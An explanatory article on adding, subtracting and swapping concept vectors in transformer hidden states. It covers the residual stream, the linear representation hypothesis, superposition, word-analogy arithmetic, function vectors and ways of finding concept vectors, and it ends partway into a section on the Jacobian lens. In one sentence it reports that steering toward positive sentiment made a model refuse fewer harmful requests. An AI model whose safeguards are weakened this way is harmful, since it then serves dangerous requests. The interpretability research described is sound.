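# Adding, Subtracting and Exchanging Concepts as Vectors in Transformer Layers

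## What would it mean to add or subtract a concept inside a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents each piece of a text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors step by step until they yield a prediction of the next piece. Many concepts, such as a sentiment or a country, correspond at least roughly to vectors of the same kind. Researchers can therefore pause the model partway through its calculation, add a concept's vector to the model's vectors or subtract it from them, and let the calculation continue. This doesn't change the model's weights, which were fixed by training.

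*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a simple example. The experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and the model answered "Soccer". They ran the prompt again, but subtracted the part of the model's activations that lay along a vector for Soccer and added an equal amount of a vector for Rugby. The model then answered "Rugby". They also exchanged France for China.

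### The running sum

First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each one a number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the word "cat" might become token 1777. The model then looks up token 1777 in a table to find its starting vector, called the embedding. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

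The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first is attention. It consists of several "heads" that work in parallel, and each head copies information from the vectors of other tokens into the vector of the current one. (This is how the vector for "bank" can come to reflect an earlier mention of a river.) The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what it finds. Each computes an output, and the model adds that output to the vector:

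new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The layer adds the attention output to the state before the MLP computes its own output. If the state had two entries instead of thousands, attention might add (0, 2) to a state of (1, 0), and the MLP might then add (1, −1), giving (2, 1) at the end of the layer.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, which is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. An experimenter who adds a vector is therefore doing what every layer does. The added vector stays in the sum until something cancels it. Layers may also subtract, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove earlier material by adding its negative.

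An added vector affects the model's output in two ways. It stays in the residual stream as an added term through the final layer, and it also changes the input from which every later layer computes its own output. Attention and MLPs are not linear, so doubling the vector need not double the change in the output. The addition is exact where it is made, but only experiments can show whether the effect on the model's answer is even approximately additive.

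The effect of an added vector also depends on its size relative to the hidden state it joins, because the model normalises that state, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, before each part of a layer takes it as input and again before the final prediction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore set the size of their additions as a fraction of the hidden state's length. At the layers they studied, the average variance per entry among texts with the same label was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so an addition large enough to overwhelm the Llama model's state would be negligible in the Gemma model's.

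After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Each row of the unembedding is a vector for one token, so moving the final hidden state in the direction of the row for "Rugby" raises the score of "Rugby". The middle layers have no such ready-made table, so researchers have to find the vectors some other way.

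### Length, angle and projection

Most of what follows uses four ideas from school geometry, which work the same way in two dimensions as in ten thousand. For example, a hidden state might be h = (3, 4), with a concept along the direction u = (1, 0).

The length of h is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The dot product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, so h · u = 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine, here 3/5 = 0.6. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they stand at right angles (are "orthogonal"), and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Finally, the projection of h onto u is the part of h that lies along u, which is (3, 0). What remains is (0, 4). Braun writes this split for any state and any direction of length 1 as

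h = (the rest) + (h · u) u

and the number h · u then serves as the amount of the concept in the state. Adding two units of the concept gives (5, 4). Subtracting all of it gives (0, 4). The first operation depends on how long a vector one adds, the second only on which way the vector points. Researchers call the first kind of operation steering.

Now suppose a second concept lies along w = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 and has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Adding two units of u to h raises h · w from 5 to 6.2, so strengthening the first concept also strengthens the second.

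### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that this geometry describes how networks store meaning goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It now goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and it has become a very popular name: Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Written out, it treats a hidden state as a weighted sum,

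h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where b is a constant baseline, each W is the direction of one concept (interpretability researchers usually say "feature") and each x is the amount of it present.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reduced this to two rules. The first is composition as addition: "The presence of a feature is represented by adding that feature." A state that represents feedback on an informal writing style would be the sum of the vectors for those concepts. The second is intensity as scaling, which means that the length of the vector represents how strongly a feature is present, or perhaps how confident the model is that it is present. If a passage is probably about Monday, the Monday vector should be present but shorter than if the passage were certainly about Monday.

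The first rule would reduce the number of vectors a model needs. For example, a network could represent red, blue and green circles, triangles and squares by adding a colour vector to a shape vector. It would then need six vectors, three for the colours and three for the shapes, instead of one for each of the nine combinations.

Olah wrote the rules down because an earlier definition had mixed up the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they add and scale. Olah thinks only the second matters much. Some transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. This arrangement can still satisfy both rules if each day is a ray from the centre, so that moving outwards makes "Tuesday" stronger and moving around the circle turns it into Wednesday. If addition and scaling failed, Olah wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board". In November 2026,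 Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reported experimental evidence against both rules.

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the hypothesis that networks represent their features as directions. In the weak form, this is true of some or many features, and in the strong form, of all or the vast majority. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported but warned that the same evidence gives little support to the strong form, since researchers may have collected the cases that fit. The "strong feature hypothesis" adds to the strong form the assumption that every direction has a single meaning a person could identify. In a later review of the essay, Smith thought a better title would have called this hypothesis wrong outright.

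One solid counterexample would refute the strong form, which claims that every feature is a direction, but not the claim that "the vast majority" are. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because other concepts can have a direction even if one does not. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity means something definite only once it names the model, the layer, the exact definition of the concept and the texts used to test it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that steering needs only approximate linear structure that is stable enough to act on, so it can work even if the strong form is false.

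### More concepts than dimensions

If every concept had a direction at right angles to all the others, an experimenter could change one without affecting the rest. But a space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 such directions, and a language model represents far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little.

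Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks. The simplest was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present at once, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. Five directions spread evenly over a plane are 72 degrees apart, so each has a cosine of about 0.31 with its neighbours. The same happened with 20 features in five dimensions and with 80 in 20.

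When features overlap, one active feature also produces a weak signal for several others. Sparsity limits this interference because few features are active at once. The network also needs a non-linear function to filter out the weak signals, and a purely linear version of the same network never showed superposition.

Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features a layer can hold can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if later layers have to extract the features linearly. They also showed that linear extraction requires more dimensions than non-linear extraction. If only k out of m features are present at once and the decoder may be non-linear, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k)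 is enough, so doubling m adds only a fixed number of dimensions. So even if a network stores a feature as a direction, a simple weighted sum may not be able to recover it.

Superposition causes two problems when adding a concept. The first is the overlap itself, as with u and w above. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a language model refuse fewer harmful requests. The second arises earlier, when researchers estimate the vector from example texts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how other factors that happen to occur in the same examples can contaminate the estimate. For example, if all the cheerful texts are about sunshine, the vector for cheerfulness will also partly represent weather.

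### Geometry, detection and control

People who say that a model "represents a concept linearly" may mean any of three things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) therefore call the hypothesis a family of claims in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. These claims partly match a division that Lee and colleagues take from earlier work by Park and colleagues.

One claim is that the vectors for related things have a regular geometric arrangement, so that the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Researchers test this by subtracting the vectors in many such pairs and checking whether the differences point in about the same direction. Because the test does not require changing anything in the model, it cannot show whether the later layers use the pattern.

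A separate claim is that a weighted sum of the entries of h, which is a dot product with some direction, can detect whether a concept is present. Researchers train such a detector, called a probe, on the hidden states of labelled texts and score it on texts it has not seen. Its accuracy can depend heavily on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Probes for black and white discs in its hidden states were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent. Even an excellent probe shows only that the information is present, and it may be detecting something that is merely correlated with the concept.

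The most important claim for adding and subtracting concepts is that changing the hidden state along a direction changes what the model does in the way the concept would suggest. Only an intervention can test this. The experimenter alters the hidden state, lets the model continue, and compares its output with that of an unaltered run, and preferably also with that of a run where a random vector of similar effect was added.

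The direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that best controls it, because a good detector gives less weight to axes that vary for unrelated reasons. Suppose a concept moves hidden states by (1, 1), but unrelated variation gives the first axis a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The standard formula for the detector divides each entry of the shift by its variance. The result is (1/9, 1), which points about 39 degrees away from the direction in which the concept moves the hidden states.

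Yao and colleagues describe the difference more generally. If the units on one axis change from metres to centimetres, a step of 2 becomes a step of 200, while a detector's weight on that axis must shrink a hundredfold to give the same score. Steps and detectors are different kinds of object, though they look alike in computer memory, and converting one into the other requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles. Park and colleagues proposed a choice under which the two match, but their proof covers only the last layer.

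Sadeghi and Becker measured the gap in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built directions ranging in steps from one adjusted for noise as above to the plain difference between the average states of two classes of text, and tested each as both a probe and a steering vector. To make the comparison fair, they set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain difference than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

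*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also finds that a high detection score is a poor way to choose a steering vector, but differs from the previous paper on which kind of vector steers better. It studies conflicting instructions, such as requests for both bulleted and numbered lists, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A difference of averages separated the cases best, but steering with it brought the success score to only 0.156, and the model began to refuse and repeat itself. Steering with the average of four separately trained probes raised the same score from 0.132 to 0.530.

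## Does word-analogy arithmetic work on a transformer's hidden states?

Arithmetic on word vectors is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a method that learns one fixed vector for each word from the words that usually appear around it. In its best-known example, king − man + woman ≈ queen, the vectors for the four words form a rough parallelogram.

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar theory in psychology to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram in a mental space.

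Researchers score a set of word vectors by writing each analogy as a : a\* :: b : ? and taking as the answer the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to a\* − a + b. Mikolov and colleagues' test set has 19,544 such questions, on relations ranging from capital cities to plurals. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports accuracies between 40 and 75 percent on this set for the word vectors of the time.

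These scores depended on a rule, used by most researchers, that the three input words could not be answers. The sum almost never lands exactly on a word, so the nearest allowed word is taken as the answer. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) dropped the rule. For sums like king − man + woman, the nearest word was then b, the starting word ("king"), in 93 percent of cases and a\* ("woman") in another 5 percent.

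Linzen also tried formulas that ignore or reverse the offset a\* − a. For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour of b was right 70 percent of the time, because "bananas" lies close to "banana". Even subtracting the offset was right 45 percent of the time. The full formula still did better in every category. In one set of vectors it averaged 60 percent, against about 24 percent for the nearest neighbour of b, so the offsets held some information about the relations. But consistent offsets should make the questions equally easy in both directions, and when Linzen reversed the questions about well-known capitals, accuracy fell from 90 to 53 percent.

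Rogers and colleagues repeated the test on a harder set of 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Adding the offset to b usually left the result close to b, and accuracy fell as the distance between the words' vectors grew. Excluding the input words as possible answers can also exclude the correct one. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which is excluded because it is already in the question.

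*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared the parallelograms with human judgements of how similar two relations are. Some kinds of relation fitted much better than others, and part of the mismatch came from the geometry of vector spaces, which better training would not change. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) lists four earlier studies that found that the standard score mixes several different properties of the vectors. Even when the parallelogram fails, the vectors may still contain the relation. Rogers and colleagues mention a trained method that recovered some relations from the same vectors after the simple sum had failed.

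### Analogies between hidden states

A transformer's embedding table has vectors for tokens rather than words, so a word may have no single vector if the tokenizer splits it, as it may split "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". In the talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026), Sheridan Feucht, a doctoral student at Northeastern University, points out that models seem to assemble the meaning of such a word at its last token. That token's hidden state is therefore a natural replacement for the word vector.

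Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this arithmetic on hidden states from Llama-2-7b. They put the same phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" before every country and capital, so the model would read the word as a place. They ran each phrase through the model separately and saved the hidden state at the word's last token. Then they calculated, for example, Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest other state was Beijing's. This worked 47 percent of the time with raw hidden states.

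They suspected that the other things a hidden state encodes were getting in the way. The state for "boat" has to represent a vehicle that floats, but also a singular noun that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". Suppose, to make up some numbers, that a hidden state had only three entries. The first identifies the country (1 for Greece and 3 for China), the second is 1 for a capital and 0 for a country, and the third is the place of the word's first letter in the alphabet:

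- Athens = (1, 1, 1)
- Greece = (1, 0, 7)
- China = (3, 0, 3)
- Beijing = (3, 1, 2)

Athens − Greece + China is then (3, 1, −3). Its first two entries match Beijing's, but its third entry puts it 5 units from Beijing and only about 4.5 from Athens, so the nearest neighbour is Athens. Deleting the third entry from every vector gives (3, 1), and the nearest neighbour is then Beijing, the correct answer.

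In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions to delete. Feucht and colleagues took them from attention heads that copy words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) had already sorted these heads into two kinds. Token induction heads copy text literally, one token at a time, and are needed for repeating nonsense. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of whole words, and models use them to translate single words. Disabling the token heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

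Feucht's talk explains how to find attention heads that carry whole words. The experimenter gives the model a text that repeats itself, such as "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", where "cardinals" consists of the tokens "card" and "inals". The experimenter then inserts one head's output into a run on an unrelated prompt. If this raises the probability of "card" as the next token, the head copies tokens. If it raises the probability of "inals" one position later, the head probably carries the whole word.

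Two matrices determine what a head copies. V compresses a hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and O expands the result back to 4,096. Multiplying a hidden state by the product OV gives what the head would write into the residual stream if all of its attention were on that token. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads, which sit in different layers:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

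The test then goes as follows for the example. Take the hidden states for Athens, Greece and China at one layer, and multiply each by L. Calculate

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and compare the result with L times the state of every country and capital in the set. The nearest should be L·Beijing.

The transformation raised the accuracy from 47 to 80 percent, about what the model achieves when it just gets five examples of countries with their capitals in the prompt and has to name the next capital. It also helped with family words such as "uncle" and "aunt".

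For tasks that depend on spelling, the result was the opposite. A matrix built from the 80 strongest token heads worked best for coding − code + dance = dancing. On the paper's project page, Feucht and colleagues reported an accuracy of around 80 percent with this matrix, compared with around 30 percent for raw states. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" both in meaning and by an "s". Changing "search" to "searches" worked only with the token heads, since the ending has more to do with grammar than with meaning. Summing the matrices of all the model's heads usually worked less well than selecting the right heads, though not for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

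L uses all 4,096 dimensions, as a sum of 80 such matrices easily can. Feucht had expected it to keep only a small "semantic subspace" and discard everything else. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the directions that L amplifies most and set the rest to zero, accuracy stayed about the same down to 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total. So a small part of the space is enough for these analogies, even if L does not cleanly separate it from the rest.

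The test was easier than the word2vec one in that the candidates were only the words in the same task, not a whole vocabulary. It was harder in that the input words were evidently left in as candidates, since Feucht and colleagues report that wrong answers were often one of them. With input words left in, Linzen's word vectors had nearly always returned one, so 80 percent is more impressive than it looks. Still, the four vectors came from separate runs, and nobody put the sum back into the model. The experiment therefore shows that hidden states are arranged regularly, but not whether the model uses that arrangement.

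Results from newer models are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues gave 846 analogy problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, and asked people to rate the models' answers alongside earlier human answers. For each analogy, they measured how nearly parallel its two offsets were in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors from 2014. Analogies with more parallel offsets received better ratings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.193. The same measurement in the residual streams of four of the models, taken at every fourth layer, predicted the ratings less well. Its coefficients were 0.033 to 0.094, and lower still when the model read the words as part of the analogy.

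Liu and colleagues, however, used raw states, which also worked poorly in Llama-2-7b. They also found that a transformation helps. They trained one transformation to make GloVe's parallelograms more exact and applied it to every GloVe vector. The sum then ranked 13.0 percent of the language models' answers first among more than two million words, up from 6.3 percent. No one has yet reported whether concept heads would also help with the hidden states of these larger models.

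### Relations that cannot be a fixed offset

Some relations would fail the parallelogram test in any space, however well one chose the directions. The test requires a − b = a′ − b′ for any two pairs of words with the same relation. "Opposite" works in both directions: if (possible, impossible) is such a pair, then so is (impossible, possible). The test would therefore require

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

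Collecting terms gives 2 × possible = 2 × impossible, so the two words would have the same vector. The same problem arises in any relation that returns to where it started. If adding v turned each day of the week into the next, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday. Then 7v = 0, so v would be the zero vector.

Feucht and colleagues give this as their reason for not expecting a high score on the "opposite" task in the word2vec set. That seems to me too hasty for this task, because its pairs all run from a plain adjective to a negated one, as in "likely" and "unlikely". The proof rules out a single offset for opposites in general, but it still allows one that is added to get from the plain adjective to the negated one and subtracted to get back.

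Relations in which many words share an answer have a similar problem. If adding v to either Chicago or Springfield gave exactly Illinois, the two cities would have the same vector. The addition can still work approximately if the vectors for cities in the same state are close together. It is less likely to work for tasks such as naming a word's first letter, where thousands of unrelated words share an answer. Llama-2-7b's hidden states did poorly on that task.

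A cyclic relation can still be linear in a looser sense, because multiplying by a matrix can rotate a vector, and seven rotations by a seventh of a circle return it to the start. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads whose OV matrix turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "January" into "February". They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

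The inputs to these heads also had an additive structure. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Gould and colleagues trained a method to split the representation of a word like "February" into one part for "second" and another for "month". They could then add the number part of the Roman numeral III to the weekday part of "Monday" and get "Wednesday", although the method had not been trained on Roman numerals. However, it treated V as the 22nd letter of the alphabet, and the successor head did not always process the assembled vectors correctly. Still, the result shows that addition can describe how a model represents the days, even though no fixed vector can be added to each day to get the next.

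### Does the model do the addition itself?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for such sums in a model's normal processing. They gave GPT2-Medium, a small 24-layer model, a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. After each layer, they applied the unembedding to the hidden state, as if that layer were the last, to see which token ranked highest.

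From layer 15 to layer 18 the top token was "Poland". At layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw" and stayed there. The change came from the output of that layer's MLP, which the model adds to the residual stream like any other. In effect, the model had calculated

state for "Poland" + MLP output = state for "Warsaw"

If the MLP output means "capital of" and not just "Warsaw", it should also produce the capitals of other countries. To test this, Merullo and colleagues used prompts of random words that repeat a country, such as "table mug free China", so that the model would predict "China" without any cue about capitals. They then replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with the vector from the Polish question, and "Beijing" became the top prediction.

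Over all the countries, this happened 21.3 percent of the time. The correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, but in about 37 percent of cases the vector had no real effect. A vector for capitalizing words, which turns "brown" into "Brown", ranked the right word first 53.5 percent of the time, while one for the past tense did so only 7.8 percent of the time. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the capitalization vector again worked well and the other two had weaker effects. A single vector from a single prompt thus captures something general about the relation, but it is far from reliable for finding the answer.

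The mechanism also doesn't apply when the prompt already contains the answer. In that case, "Poland" never became the top prediction and the model went straight to "Warsaw", presumably by copying it with attention. Merullo and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing MLPs. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 of them lowered accuracy by 17 percent on colour questions whose answer could be copied from the prompt, and by 73 percent when the model had to capitalise the answer.

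GPT2-Medium showed no sign of the mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one, such as the nationality of a famous person. It did show the mechanism for "able" and "unable", which is consistent with the idea that adding a fixed vector can turn an adjective into its negated form.

Feucht and colleagues later speculated on their project page that the MLP's "capital of" vector may be the same as Athens − Greece multiplied by L, because that vector appears in layers after the concept heads have done their copying. If they are right, this would connect the geometry to the computation.

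Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, asked how training could produce such a sum at all. In their mathematical model, a represents a task such as "capital of" and b represents a particular case such as China. The word "China" has the vector 0.1a + b, and "Beijing" has a + b. Adding a to "China" gives

a + (0.1a + b) = 1.1a + b

which points in almost the same direction as "Beijing". They proved that a simplified transformer trained on questions and answers learns to extract a from its prompt and add it. Trained only on bare pairs of words, the same network memorises particular cases instead. The proof explains how a network could learn to use this geometry, but it assumes the geometry from the start, with all the a's and b's at right angles. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to recalling facts whose answer is a single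 token.

### Function vectors

Models can also produce opposites from a few examples, which no fixed offset between words could do. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that adding a single vector, which they call a function vector, can nevertheless make a model produce opposites.

Their method starts with prompts that contain several pairs of words, such as words and their opposites, and then a word for the model to complete. For each attention head they averaged the output at the last token over many such prompts. Next they shuffled the pairs so that the examples no longer showed any relation, and ran the model again. This time they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J they kept the 10 heads, out of 448, that helped most across many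 tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

They then gave the model a single word with no examples and added v to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Averaged over six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translations, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures count only words that the model gets right when it has ten examples. Adding the average of the whole hidden state, instead of the selected heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5 percent.

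The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt like "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J almost never continued with the opposite of X. With the antonym vector, it did so 67.7 percent of the time.

This does not contradict the proof about opposites, which concerns a vector that is the difference between a word and its answer. A function vector affects what the later layers compute from the word, so adding the same vector can have a different result for each word. With a vector for "next item", GPT-J continued "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a".

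Todd and colleagues tested whether their function vectors merely raise the scores of plausible answers. Applying the unembedding to the vector for capital cities did produce "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", so they built copies that favoured the same tokens to the same degree. For opposites, the original vector reached 48.2 percent accuracy, a copy matching its top 100 tokens reached 4.8 percent, and a copy matching the entire vocabulary reached 39.6 percent. For capitals, the copy matching the entire vocabulary reached only 29.0 percent, against 83.2 percent for the original. Function vectors also lose nearly all their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they depend on further processing. The vectors of Merullo and colleagues act in those late layers and are much more like word2vec offsets.

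Function vectors have an arithmetic of their own, in which one adds and subtracts tasks instead of words. Suppose the input is the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One vector makes the model copy the first item, another makes it copy the last, and a third makes it name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined them:

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

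The resulting vector should make the model answer "Paris". The table compares the accuracy of function vectors taken directly from examples of the combined task with the accuracy of such sums, listing the direct vector first.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 (13 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Capitalise | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
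| Form the plural | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Give the opposite | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Translate into French | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.17 |

For capitals in GPT-J, the sum beat a prompt with ten examples, which reached 0.32. In the largest model, the sum did at least as well as the direct vector on all eight tasks that Todd and colleagues tried. On French translation, however, both vectors missed most of what the largest model can do, since it got 84 percent right with ten examples. Todd and colleagues suspect that the sums work, where they do, because the model selects an item and transforms it in separate steps.

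Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, returned to the hidden states produced by prompts of this kind. They studied six models of 6 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks, and looked for the 30 directions along which the hidden states vary most. Along each direction they tried to predict the state at the answer from the state at the question word and the state at the separator between them:

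answer = α × question + β × separator + γ

The fit was poor in early layers and much better in late ones. On the opposites task, each model's three best fits had an average R² between 0.86 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. Shuffling the answers lowered the average to about 0.01.

This formula is more flexible than a word2vec offset, which would require α to be 1. With α = −1 and γ = 10, for example, the formula maps 3 to 7 and 7 to 3, so it can fit a relation that runs both ways. This flexibility also makes a good fit less informative. Distinguishing Beijing from Tokyo may depend on directions that the formula predicts badly, and anything that shifts the question, separator and answer together, such as their place in the prompt, could raise R² without any analogy. Lee and Vijayan did show that the directions matter. Enlarging the final separator's component along the best three directions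 changed the answer in at least 96 percent of trials in three of the four models they tested, compared with at most 25 percent for the worst three directions. But changing an answer is easier than changing it to a chosen one, which requires a vector for the concept to be inserted.

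## How is a concept's vector found?

Most methods for finding a concept's vector start from example texts. Others start from a large dictionary of directions that a second network has learned, or from the words the model can output. All of them work on one layer at a time. Different methods can give very different vectors for the same concept.

### Averages over texts

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. The experimenter collects some texts about the concept and some other texts, runs them all through the model, records the hidden states at one layer and subtracts the averages:

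v = average state on texts about the concept − average state on the other texts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for 500 concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that included it, and the model under study wrote 72 ordinary answers. The states were averaged over every token. Other researchers record only one state per text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* asked Claude to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the state just before the answer, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts.

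Centring subtracts the average over many concepts from each concept's vector, which removes what they all share. For example, the average states might be (10, 1, 0, 0) for texts about rings, (10, 0, 1, 0) for trees and (10, 0, 0, 1) for triangles, where the first entry only marks a text as mathematical. If cooking recipes have the state (0, 0, 0, 0), subtracting it changes nothing, and any two of the three vectors have a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting the average of the three instead gives (0, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3) for rings, which has a cosine of −0.5 with the centred vector for trees. With more concepts, this cosine approaches zero.

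Real vectors behave similarly. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared the vectors of 136 mathematical concepts in four models. When the other texts were about mathematics in general, two concepts' vectors had an average cosine between 0.68 and 0.79. Centring brought this average to zero. In one case, adding an uncentred vector at high strength made a model write almost nothing but connectives like "So", "Therefore" and "Let", so the shared part seems to have been the style of a mathematical derivation. The same problem affects the AxBench data, in which many concepts share their ordinary answers. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.73 between vectors for concepts of the same genre.

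Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that centring also improved steering in all three models they tested. But it doesn't help if the examples of the concept come mostly from one topic. When they drew about 90 percent of the examples from a single topic, the centred vector had a cosine of 0.85 with that topic's direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. They then filtered the vector, keeping only directions along which the concept's texts differ from the common average more than other concepts' texts do. Its cosine with the topic's direction fell to 0.07 and its score recovered to 0.543, although they gave the filter no information about topics.

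### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe needs the same labelled texts. Training adjusts a vector w until

sigmoid(h · w)

is close to 1 for states from texts about the concept and close to 0 for the rest, where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since w has as many entries as a hidden state, one can also add it to a hidden state. But training chose it only for telling the texts apart.

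A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)
ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, calculates the amount z of each feature in the state, and σ sets small amounts to zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the state from those amounts. Training penalises the error in ĥ and the number of features in use. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, has hidden states with 3,584 entries. A typical SAE for it has about 131,000 features.

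Each feature has two vectors, a column of W_enc that detects it and a row of W_dec that the SAE adds when the feature is present. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), researchers usually take the decoder row as the concept vector because a good detector also has to cancel out other signals, so the encoder column needn't look like the feature itself. Finding out what a feature means is harder. Usually another language model reads texts in which the feature is active and proposes a label. The dictionary may also have no feature for the desired concept.

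### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Researchers can also train the vector directly. They add a vector v to the hidden state at every token, measure how probable the model finds example answers that contain the concept, and adjust v to make them more probable. The weights of the model stay fixed. The quantity to minimise is

−Σ log P(next token of the answer | earlier tokens, with h + v in place of h)

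This requires only positive examples, and it optimises what the model writes rather than how well the vector detects the concept. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector w both to detect the concept and to steer what the model writes. It measures h · w at each token, averages the largest values in the text, and adds w multiplied by that average. An extra penalty keeps h · w small at the other tokens.

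### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from the unembedding W, whose rows are the vectors for tokens at the end of the model, and computes the corresponding vectors at an earlier layer. It needs no labels or examples of the concept.

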